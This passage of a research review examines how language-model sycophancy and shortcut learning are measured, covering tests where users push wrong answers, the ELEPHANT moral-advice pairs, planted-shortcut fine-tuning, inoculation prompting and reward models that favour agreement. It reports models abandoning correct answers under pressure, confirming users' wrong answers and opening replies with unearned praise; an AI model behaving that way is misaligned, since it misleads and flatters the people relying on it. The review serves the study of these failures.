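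Other tests challenge the model without proposing an answer. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models questions in six languages and then put pressure on them, for instance by saying that the answer was incorrect. They recorded whether the first answer was right and whether the model changed it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a right answer in 23.4% of all trials and Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 22.9%. Because Llama's first answer was right less often, it abandoned about half of its right answers, compared with a little over a third for Qwen.

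Pokharel and Agrawal use "honest uncertainty" for a model that keeps a wrong answer and "uninformed deference" for one that changes it. These names are misleading because a user who calls a wrong answer incorrect is right, and the model has good reason to reconsider. Their classification does not record whether the new answer was correct, so it groups successful corrections with changes from one wrong answer to another.

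### When a student mentions an answer

Arvin (2025) covered all four combinations in *Check My Work?*. Five OpenAI models answered the 14,042 questions of MMLU in five versions, written as a student might ask them. One version mentioned no answer. Two asked "Is it …?", one about the right answer and one about a wrong answer. In the other two, the student was torn between the right answer and a wrong one, or between two wrong ones.

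The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right when the student mentioned no answer. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. A student who mentioned the right answer was thus about 30 points more likely to get a correct reply than one who mentioned only wrong answers. For GPT-4o the difference was about 8 points. Averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of student, the changes for GPT-4.1-nano would have cancelled out almost exactly.

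Even GPT-4.1-nano was somewhat selective about which suggestions it followed, although right and wrong suggestions changed its accuracy by about the same amount. Right suggestions could only raise accuracy on the 32% of questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, and the 14.7-point gain is 46% of these. Wrong suggestions could only lower accuracy on the other 68%, and the 15-point loss is 22% of those. The model may have been selective only because it was less certain when it was wrong. Arvin found that suggestions had little effect on options the model considered either very likely or very unlikely.

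The shifts could be large on a single question. In one example, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option B a probability of 63.7%. When the student asked about C, the probability of C rose from 20.7% to 98.9%. When the student was torn between A and D, the probability of D rose from 14.2% to 99.9%.

It is less clear that the student's opinion caused these shifts, since a language model may choose an option simply because the prompt has just mentioned it. Arvin checked whether answers moved towards the mentioned options in particular. Across the four versions that mentioned an option, GPT-4.1-nano switched to a mentioned option on 18.8% of questions and to another option on 2.8%. This result fits both explanations, and separating them requires a version in which the same option appears but nobody favours it or, as in *BASIL*, somebody other than the user does.

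Arvin also cites an estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU's answer labels are wrong. This hardly affects a 30-point difference, but it matters for the best models in PARROT, which also takes its questions from MMLU. GPT-5 missed 7.8% of PARROT's questions, so some of its errors may be correct answers to mislabelled questions, and some of the expert's "wrong" options may be right.

### Training against sycophancy can make a model ignore evidence

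Developers who train a model to score well on a one-sided test may teach it to be stubborn. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, examined this with conversations of two turns. The model first answers a question on its own. If it is right, the user replies "I think the answer is …", names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" If it is wrong, it receives a reference note that supports the right answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. The two scores are

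yielding rate = right answers given up under pressure ÷ answers right at first,

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ answers wrong at first.

In another condition, the user presents the note's content as their own claim. The table shows each model's average over four datasets before extra training.

| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, same content as the user's claim |
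|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 yielded to pressure far less than Llama-3.1 but corrected its mistakes almost as often, so a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. All four models were also less likely to accept the same information from the user than from a reference note, whereas a simple tendency to agree with the user would produce the opposite pattern.

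Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, one marked as better. In one version, the better reply kept a right answer under pressure. On EX-FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, this lowered Llama-3.1's yielding rate by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the updating rate by 53.7 points with a reference note and 48.9 with the user's claim. The gap between accepting evidence and yielding to pressure shrank by 20.8 points, so the model had become less selective, although a test of pressure alone would have shown a large improvement.

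This kind of training did not always reduce updating. On PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, it cut Llama-3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by about 10. Across the two Llama models and Gemma, the training reduced yielding in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of these, but they include any fall in either updating rate, and some falls were as small as one to three points. In five of the nine, at least one updating rate fell by more than ten points. For Qwen3, which yielded little to begin with, the training raised yielding on every dataset.

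Training on both goals together worked better. On EX-FEVER, it lowered Llama-3.1's yielding by 26.4 points and slightly raised its updating. But across all four models, it failed to improve both abilities in seven of 16 combinations. The results show that resisting pressure and accepting evidence can conflict in training, but they don't show that the conflict is unavoidable.

The design leaves out two useful cases, pressure that comes with evidence and evidence that supports a wrong answer. A model could therefore get perfect scores on the main pair of measures by accepting anything labelled as a reference note and ignoring everything else. Misleading notes would reveal this shortcut, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their test has none.

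Shapira and colleagues found a similar conflict in larger models without training them. They instructed four models from OpenAI and Anthropic not to defer to the user. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to accept claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools. The drop in deference to the user correlated closely with the drop in acceptance of these other sources (0.87, where 1 is perfect). Half of the claims were correct, so some of the updates the models no longer made would have fixed mistakes. Because they compared each model with itself, the pattern can't come only from some models being more confident than others.

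### Hearing a quarrel from each side

Personal advice has no answer key, but testers can still check whether a model contradicts itself. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's consensus on each post was that the writer was not at fault. They used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's point of view. The models under test saw each version separately and had to answer only whether the narrator was at fault.

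If both versions describe the same events, a model with a settled view of who was to blame should clear one narrator and blame the other. A model that sides with whoever is speaking clears both. The pair works like a contrast set, because the narrator's wish for approval stays the same and the verdict should change. But testers need to know only that the two verdicts should differ, not which of them is right. The moral sycophancy score is

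pairs in which the model clears both narrators ÷ all pairs.

The 11 models averaged 48%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65% and Llama-3-8B scored 68%.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model clears narrators overall. A model that decided by coin toss would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs, so GPT-5's 22% is just below chance. A model that ignored the story and cleared a random 69% of narrators would score 48%, the same as the average. A model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score of zero, although it would contradict itself as much as one that cleared everybody. Reporting the share of pairs with opposite verdicts would solve this, because all three hypothetical models would score badly.

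Clearing both narrators is not always a contradiction either, because sometimes nobody is at fault. The forum has a verdict for this, which GPT-5 used for one post when it could answer freely, but the two-option format excludes it. When the models replied in their own words, they validated both narrators' feelings in 60% of pairs and accepted both framings of the conflict in 76%. Validating both is much weaker evidence of a contradiction than clearing both, because a considerate adviser might well sympathise with both people in a quarrel.

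Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the narrator was no longer the user. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and it rose by a point for Llama-3.3-70B. If these models had cleared narrators mainly to please the user, the share should have fallen further. They may instead have favoured whichever side of the story they were given, since a one-sided account can be persuasive whoever tells it.

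Both versions therefore need to contain the same facts. Alexis Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the pairs in 2026 and found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewrite leaves out what the wrongdoer did, clearing both narrators may be reasonable. When Wang kept only the faithful pairs, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

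If the faithful pairs are the other 48%, the rate must have been about 25 points higher on the faulty ones. Missing details are the obvious explanation, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. Short, simple conflicts are probably easier to retell accurately, and it may also be easier to see who was at fault in them. Repairing the faulty rewrites and retesting them would show how much of the difference comes from the missing details.

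Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. It cleared both narrators in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that reasoning helps, though a comparison of two models is limited evidence. Changing the prompt had the most effect when the model was already uncertain, as in Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios.

Other parts of ELEPHANT lack contrasting cases. One contains 3,777 statements with questionable assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and the models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. Without similar statements whose assumptions are reasonable, the test cannot show whether models distinguish between the two. Overcorrection is a risk here too. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models dropped all reassurance, even where it was appropriate.

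### Forced choices, stated opinions and short exchanges

Released models differ greatly in how they respond to a wrong suggestion, and the best rarely adopt one in a multiple-choice test. These results may not carry over well to ordinary use, because small changes to the test can change which model looks better.

PARROT and Arvin's tests rank GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in opposite orders. In PARROT, where an expert confidently asserts a wrong answer, GPT-4o switched to that answer on 8.1% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 3.8%. In Arvin's tests, where a student tentatively mentions an answer, GPT-4o switched to the mentioned option on 4.4% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 6.2%. Both took their questions from MMLU, but they differed in the user's tone, in whether the user could be right, and in whether the model had to explain its answer, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

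Pokharel and Agrawal varied the wording of the user's challenge within one test. When the user flatly called right answers on TruthfulQA incorrect, GPT-5.4 mini gave up 38.7% of them and Qwen 2.5 7B gave up 30.9%. When the user said that most people disagreed, the order reversed, with GPT-5.4 mini giving up 17.1% and Qwen 47.4%. Results from one challenge therefore did not show which model would give way more under the other. Qwen was most accurate in English but also gave up right answers most often in English, 64% of them on TruthfulQA compared with 10% in Japanese.

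All of these users openly state a doubt or a preferred answer. Cheng and colleagues point out that people seeking advice rarely do this. Their beliefs show in how they tell a story or in what they take for granted, so a tester who wants to reverse such a belief has to rewrite the whole message. The rewrite may then also change the facts, as it did in half of the retold quarrels.

Follow rates can also differ when answers are open-ended. Çelebi and colleagues gave three models 100 difficult science questions without answer options and had another model judge the replies. The follow rate was 14% for GPT-5, 27% for GPT-4.1 and 63% for GPT-4. The order was the same as in the multiple-choice test, but the rates for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were about three times as high. The new questions were also much harder, and GPT-5 got only 58% of them right when the prompt contained no claim, so the higher rates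 may come from uncertainty rather than the format. Asking the same questions with and without answer options would separate the two effects.

Most of these tests also end after one or two exchanges, whereas a real user can keep objecting. Fanous and colleagues found that models that had given in to the user usually continued to do so, with a persistence of 78.5%. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduces a benchmark of longer, free-form conversations. Within each model family, larger models had sycophancy rates up to 81.4% lower, and models optimised for reasoning had rates up to 21.6% lower. Longer conversations are more realistic but harder to control, because each model's replies change what the user would naturally say next, so after a few turns two models are no longer answering the same prompt.

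## Training experiments that plant a known shortcut

Developers of released models rarely publish how often the users in their training data were right, so a tester can show that a user's opinion influences such a model but can't trace the influence to the training data. Researchers can get around this by training their own model on data with a planted shortcut. They can choose how often the cue goes with the right answer, and can train a second copy of the model on the same examples without that link. If the two copies score differently on the same test, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference.

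### Reversing the link between opinion and answer

Matton and colleagues ran this experiment with user opinions. They used PRM800K, a public dataset of model-written solutions to math problems in which people have marked each step as right or wrong. The training set contained one right and one wrong solution to each of 1,750 problems, and the test set contained one of each for 1,300 other problems. Each item ended with one of the three opinions described earlier. In the main training set, the opinion "incorrect" again appeared with 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones.

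The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families on these data. The main score was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right solution a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model scores 1 if it ranks every right solution above every wrong one, 0.5 if it guesses, and 0 if it ranks every wrong solution above every right one.

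The table shows the six models' average results on three tests that contain the same solutions and differ only in the opinions. The first row shows calculated results for a grader that looks only at whether the user called the solution incorrect.

| Model | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by the opinion alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
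| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| No fine-tuning, opinion deleted | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.619 |

Models trained with the shortcut score much higher on the ordinary test than models trained on balanced data. When the planted link is reversed, the shortcut models fall to 0.062, while the balanced models stay at 0.688. The solutions in the reversed test can still be graded, since the balanced models do so with moderate success, so the planted link explains the difference.

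All three scores are consistent with models that followed the user's opinion whenever the user called only one of the two solutions incorrect, and otherwise judged the solutions by their content, a little better than chance. In the reversed test, following the opinion ranks the right solution first in 0.25% of all pairs and the wrong one first in 90.25%. In the other 9.5%, the opinion doesn't separate the solutions. If the model ranks a share A of those pairs correctly, its AUROC is 0.0025 + 0.095A, so a score of 0.062 gives A = 63%. The same reasoning gives 63% for the test with no link and 62% for the ordinary test.

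Without fine-tuning, these models scored 0.113, which is the 11% reported earlier. Most of their deference to the user predated the experiment. Fine-tuning with the shortcut increased it slightly, and fine-tuning on balanced data removed nearly all of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training data can remove reliance on a user's opinion than that it can create such reliance.

### A cue the models had hardly used before

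The experiment with biographies of attorneys and paralegals, where gender was the shortcut, shows more clearly that planting a link in the training data can make a model rely on it. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 0.814 when gender matched the usual pattern and 0.762 when it was reversed, so gender had little influence. After training on data in which 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men, they scored 0.988 on the ordinary test and 0.271 on the reversed one. Models trained on balanced biographies scored 0.938 on the reversed test.

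The researchers also varied the strength of the link. In the next table, a strength of 75% means that the user called 75% of wrong solutions incorrect, or that 75% of attorneys were men. Each test reversed the link used in training.

| Strength in training | Ranks by the cue alone | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 0.50 | 0.706 | 0.949 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.380 | 0.878 |
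| 95% | 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.271 |

Part of the decline in each column comes from the tests, because models trained with a stronger link were also tested on a more extreme reversal. To correct for this, we can rescale the scores so that 0% represents the models trained without a link and 100% represents a model that uses only the cue. The models are then at 71% with the weaker link and 98% with the stronger one in mathematics, and at 10% and 75% in the occupation task. Reliance on the cue therefore grew with the strength of the link in both tasks, and it was much greater in mathematics, where the models were worse at judging the content. The log-odds model predicts this difference, because the same shift changes more verdicts when the content leaves the answer uncertain.

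The 10% figure also shows that a correlation in the training data need not have much effect. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) makes the general point using a mathematical model with one stable feature and one shortcut. Correlation in training, learned reliance on the shortcut, and failure at test time are separate, and one can occur without another.

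These experiments used one training run per model, and the 100 BERT models of 2019 showed how much results can differ between runs. But a difference of 0.6 in an average over six models is too large for that variation to explain.

### Averaging over the possible opinions

Because the shortcut was known, Matton and colleagues could also try to cancel its effect without retraining. They presented each test solution three times, once with each opinion, and averaged the three predictions, so the result no longer depended on which opinion the user had given. For the models fine-tuned with the 95% link, this raised the score on the reversed test from 0.062 to 0.700, about the same as with balanced training. In the occupation task, averaging over the two genders raised that score from 0.271 to 0.913.

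The models had therefore kept some ability to grade solutions, which the opinion had been hiding. In a second version of the experiment, fine-tuning trained only the final verdict and not the prediction of the whole text. Models with balanced training scored 0.791 on the reversed test, but averaging raised the shortcut-trained models only from 0.077 to 0.676. The remaining gap of 0.115 looks like ability that they never acquired, perhaps because the opinion already explained most of the training answers. With the weaker 75% link, averaging reached 0.796, leaving no gap. A shortcut can therefore lower a model's score on a reversed test both by changing how it answers and by limiting what it learns.

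Averaging the predictions over the three versions restores the ranking of solutions but doesn't classify them accurately. If a predicted probability above 50% counts as "correct", the averaged predictions were right only 52% of the time, compared with 57% after balanced training. "Unsure" raised the prediction as much as "correct" did, so two of the three versions push the average up. With the shifts calculated earlier, the average exceeds 50% for any solution whose content suggests more than about a 13% chance of being right, so almost every solution is classified as correct.

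Another version weighted each opinion by the probability the model assigned to the text containing it. Fine-tuning on the whole text had trained the models to expect opinions that usually fit the solutions, so the weights gave extra information about whether a solution was right. The score rose to 0.745 and the share of right verdicts to 62%. But when fine-tuning had trained the models to predict only the verdict, the weights were misleading and this version did worse than the plain average.

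### Training data in which the user is never wrong

A link of 95% leaves a few training items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues created a dataset with no such items for *Selective Generalization* (2025). It trains models to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. In some conversations the user asks for the GCD, and in the others the user proposes an answer, which is always correct, and asks whether it is right. A model can fit these data equally well by checking the user's answer or by confirming whatever the user proposes. The data contain no example of sycophancy, because every confirmation is accurate.

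After training on this dataset, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model became more accurate when the user gave no answer. It also improved on remainder problems, which the dataset never mentions but are part of calculating a GCD. Items where the user proposes the right answer can't show which rule the model has learned, because confirming the answer is correct under both. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the model confirmed it more often than it had before training.

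Azarbal and colleagues counted such a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked the question directly. This excludes questions that were too hard for the model, which most contrast sets can't exclude. By this measure, sycophancy also increased on other mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on capital cities and medical advice. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

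They then tried to prevent the effect by adding a few examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city. These examples did not stop the model from confirming wrong GCDs. Giving the examples more weight worked, but the model lost its mathematical improvement. Only corrections of wrong GCDs protected the model on GCD problems. As with BERT on HANS, testing only on the topic of the added examples would have made the problem look solved.

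*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested a different remedy on an adapted version of the dataset. In a typical training example, the user thinks that the GCD of 192 and 160 is 32. The reply starts with "Excellent work!" and only then goes through the calculation. A model trained on such replies learns to give its verdict before working out the answer, which may contribute to the effect.

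The remedy was to add an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct", and leave it out at test time. The idea is that the instruction accounts for the agreement, so the model is less likely to learn agreement as its normal behaviour. Most instructions of this kind reduced the rate at which the model confirmed wrong answers, on GCDs and in other areas, with a small loss of accuracy on GCD problems. Unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" had little effect, as did even the best of seven test-time warnings that the user might be wrong.

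This comparison holds the test questions, the training answers and the starting model fixed, so it is further evidence that the way a model learns from one-sided data causes the failure. However, the method is sensitive to wording, and changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. The two scores measure accuracy when the user gives no answer and how often the model confirms a wrong answer. Neither covers cases where the user gives a correct answer, so a model that had learned to contradict every user would do well on both.

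Wichers and colleagues planted a second shortcut in restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and the others scored 0 to 2. The test reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that ambiance goes with higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The same instruction with shoe size in place of ambiance was far less effective. The instruction therefore has to name the right cue, which limits the method to shortcuts that somebody has already noticed.

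### Consistent answers can be consistently sycophantic

Another possible remedy is to train a model to answer the same way whether or not the cue is present. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained models on GCD data in which the user is always right, and excluded the runs in which this did not produce sycophancy. They then applied seven methods that reward various kinds of agreement between a model's own outputs. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs.

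Two of the methods seem designed for this problem. Bias-augmented consistency training takes the model's reply to a clean prompt, such as a request for the GCD of 56 and 21, and trains the model to give the same reply when the user suggests 14. Activation consistency training matches the model's internal activity across the two prompts instead of its replies. Yet the rate of confirming wrong answers rose by an average of 10.0 percentage points with the first method and 18.8 with the second. The first result is uncertain because sycophancy fell in 35% of that method's 20 runs, compared with 10% of runs with the second method.

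Africa and Mani attribute this to the models' initial behaviour. These methods copy the model's behaviour on clean prompts. The models in earlier studies usually answered such prompts accurately, but the models here were already sycophantic, and their replies to clean prompts often showed it. This explanation is less obvious when the user has proposed nothing to agree with, although a reply could still include the habitual praise.

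Training the models on their own most likely replies, without selecting for consistency, left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Among Llama 3.1 versions, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in models that had only learned to predict text, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in those that had also been trained to follow instructions. Consistency training had no overall effect on the planted link between ambiance and sentiment, and as many runs improved as got worse.

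After consistency training, then, a low flip rate may mean only that the model is reliably wrong.

One-sided training data can also teach a model the opposite shortcut. *Zuse* (2026), a paper about a model for European languages, describes training a small model to ignore notes planted in its input that told it which option to choose. In one run, the share of notes the model followed fell from 37.6% to 0.2%, but its accuracy was still higher with the notes (81.7%) than without them (75.6%). Every note in training had named a wrong option, so the model could use the note to rule one out.

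The developers then let some of the notes name the right option. The model now followed 16.8% of them, and its accuracy was 71.9% with notes and 75.5% without. These figures look worse but are more credible, because the notes no longer raised accuracy. The new run also left out some other training examples, so the change to the notes may not explain the whole difference. Accuracy that rises when a prompt is meant to mislead the model is still a useful warning sign, but it would be easy to miss in a sycophancy test where the user is always wrong.

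### Reward models that favour agreement

Shortcuts can also arise without anyone planting them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) points out that if the preferred replies in the training data mostly agree with the user, the reward model can use agreement as a shortcut.

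In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's error above correcting it. They took factual questions and added either a user's false belief or a user's objection to a right answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so the reward models did not favour agreement in general.

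The researchers then checked whether these differences predicted behaviour. They drew several replies from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more replies made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence that the reward can push a model towards or away from sycophancy, depending on the question. Because the push shifts the log-odds, it changes the probability of sycophancy most where the model was undecided.

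The experiment is weaker evidence that the user's opinion caused the reward model to prefer the false answer. A reward model that doesn't know the answer might prefer the false one even if no user had suggested it. Scoring the same answers without the user's belief would separate ignorance from a preference for agreement. The agreeing and correcting replies may also differ in length or tone, which could affect their scores.

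### Sycophancy from data that do not show it

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which searching the training data for sycophantic examples would not have revealed the cause of a model's sycophancy. They studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked each version 1,000 exam questions that all their models could answer, then objected to the right answer in one of eleven ways. The model gave up the right answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it.

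The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a chosen reply more probable relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen replies, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. When users objected, the large model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one.

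Almost none of this behaviour was visible in the data. Only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of these, and none of those corrections led to sycophantic agreement. A language model judge labelled 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one reply in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the chosen reply just 10.6% of the time. Judging by these figures, training should have taught the model to correct users.

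Blank and colleagues then trained 15 versions, using different pairs of models to write the chosen and rejected replies. The more sycophantic the writer of the chosen replies was relative to the writer of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained version was. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation. In one comparison, they kept the texts from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B and swapped only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". The version trained with the original labels gave up right answers at a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% for the version trained with the swapped labels.

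The signal was also spread thinly through the data. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method rated as most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, while training on about 75,000 randomly selected pairs produced the full effect. Training on the chosen replies alone produced less than half of that effect, so the contrast between the two replies in each pair mattered.

These results leave some doubt about what the models learned. Swapping the labels reverses every difference between a large model and a tiny one, including differences in quality and style. Larger models were often more sycophantic in this test, so the ratio of the writers' rates partly reflects their sizes. Pairing two equally capable writers that differ in sycophancy would be a better test. Because every user in the test objected to a right answer, a rate of 0.6% could reflect either good judgement or a refusal to change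 any answer.

Preference training has had mixed effects on sycophancy, including in the nine comparisons of Yang and colleagues, and the choice of models that write the training replies may help explain why. Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic during its original preference training, which used replies from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from the large and small Qwen models, Tülu 3's rate of sycophancy more than doubled. A model can therefore learn to defer to users even though the visible training examples didn't reward deferring. Failing a contrast set test can show that a model defers, but not that it learned to do so from a link between opinions and right answers in the data.

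### Planted words and worst-subgroup accuracy

Other experiments plant single words instead of opinions. *Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called Shortcut Guardrail on sentiment, toxicity and natural language inference tasks, with both natural and planted shortcuts. The method doesn't need the original training data or a list of suspected shortcuts. It finds the words that most influence a trained model's predictions, then trains a small added module to keep the model's internal representation of a text similar when any one word is missing.

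Wizwand's *Text Classification on CivilComments controlled shortcut injection*, a table of benchmark results, lists accuracy on online comments with a planted shortcut. With standard training, accuracy was 52.2% overall and 21.6% on the worst subgroup. Shortcut Guardrail raised these to 57.2% and 39.6%. The best of three other methods reached 53.6% and 26.0%.

The method raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by a substantial 18 points, and the average also rose, so it did more than move errors from one subgroup to another. But if each comment is labeled either toxic or non-toxic, random guessing would get about 50% on every subgroup. The improved model still scores below that on its worst subgroup and only slightly above it overall. The method mostly reduced the model's reliance on the planted cue, and the model remained poor at detecting toxicity.

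The type of classifier can also affect reliance on a shortcut. Most classifiers learn to predict a label from a text, while a generative classifier learns how probable a text is under each label and picks the label that fits best. *Generative vs Discriminative* (2026) found that when the cue was easy to pick up, generative classifiers had competitive average accuracy but much lower worst-subgroup accuracy. Some researchers had hoped that the generative approach would protect against shortcuts. The same result appeared in controlled experiments with models of equal capacity, so differences in size do not explain it.

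### Small models and artificial links

Almost all of these experiments used models far smaller than current flagship systems. The models had up to 12 billion parameters in the opinion experiments, 2 billion in the inoculation experiment on GCDs, and 7 or 8 billion in the experiments that trained on neutral preference data. Africa and Mani included models with 70 billion parameters but ran each setting only once.

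It is hard to predict how the results would change with model size. In Matton and colleagues' experiments, the same planted link had less effect on the task the models were better at. A flagship model that can solve most of the mathematics problems might therefore learn to check the solutions and largely ignore the user. But the larger models that Blank and colleagues tested tended to abandon correct answers more often. A fair comparison across sizes would require problems that are about equally hard for each model before training.

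The planted links are also simpler than natural ones. The user's opinion was always one of three fixed sentences in the same place, whereas real users express doubt in many ways. A pattern this varied may be harder for a model to learn than a fixed sentence, but it would also be harder for a tester to remove.

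## Subgroups named in advance and subgroups found in the data

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the data know which test items it should affect. With ordinary data, testers can either name a suspected shortcut and measure accuracy on the subgroups it defines, or search a model's results for groups of items on which it does badly.

### Six subgroups defined by negation words

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) named their subgroups in advance. For the inference dataset MNLI, the shortcut was the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which are associated with the contradiction label in both MNLI and SNLI. Combining the three possible answers with the presence or absence of these words gives six subgroups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021)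 reused these subgroups and listed their sizes in the training data.

| Right answer | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

When a negation word is present, the correct answer is "contradiction" 76% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. Answering "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears is wrong for only 3,513 of the 206,175 examples (1.7%), so those examples hardly affect average accuracy.

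With ordinary training, BERT averaged 82.5% on the test set but got only 65.7% on its worst subgroup. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, although Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly the same ones from BERT (81.0% and 66.4%) in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. The gap is too large to come from the downward bias of an observed minimum, since chance would move the score of even a 100-item subgroup by only about four points. But the gap alone doesn't show that BERT relied on negation words, because sentences with a negation may be harder to judge.

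### Training for the worst subgroup

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead looked for the model θ that minimises

the largest, over all subgroups g, of the average loss of θ on g.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives each subgroup a weight during training and raises the weights of subgroups with a high current loss. It requires a subgroup label for every training example, but the finished model does not need these labels for test items.

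At first the method barely helped, and accuracy on the worst subgroup was 66.4%. BERT classified about 99% of the training examples correctly even in its worst subgroup and did poorly there only on new items, so there was almost no training loss for the new weights to act on. The weights had more effect when training stopped before the model fitted all the examples. Worst-subgroup accuracy then rose to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training also stopped early. Average accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%.

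Both models answered the same test questions, so difficulty cannot explain the 12-point gain. The gain also did not come from sacrificing another subgroup, since all six must have scored at least 77.7%. BERT could therefore do better on these items than it did after ordinary training.

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simpler methods do as well as group DRO. One method discards examples until all subgroups are the same size, and another samples small subgroups more often. The comparison used MNLI, two image datasets and CivilComments, a toxicity dataset whose subgroups are based on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table gives worst-subgroup accuracy.

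| Training | MNLI | CivilComments | Average of all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Discarding examples | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Sampling small subgroups more often | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Simple balancing came within about two points of group DRO on average, but MNLI was a clear exception. Cutting all six subgroups to the size of the smallest leaves 9,126 examples, which means discarding about 96% of the data to remove a cue that appears in only 7% of examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this much data cancels most of the benefit.

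The researchers also found that subgroup labels matter most for choosing between trained models. Each method produced many candidate models, with different settings and training lengths. When the researchers chose the candidate with the highest average accuracy instead of the one with the highest worst-subgroup accuracy, the worst-subgroup score fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who looks only at averages can therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut over one that avoids it.

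### A low score can point to the wrong subgroup

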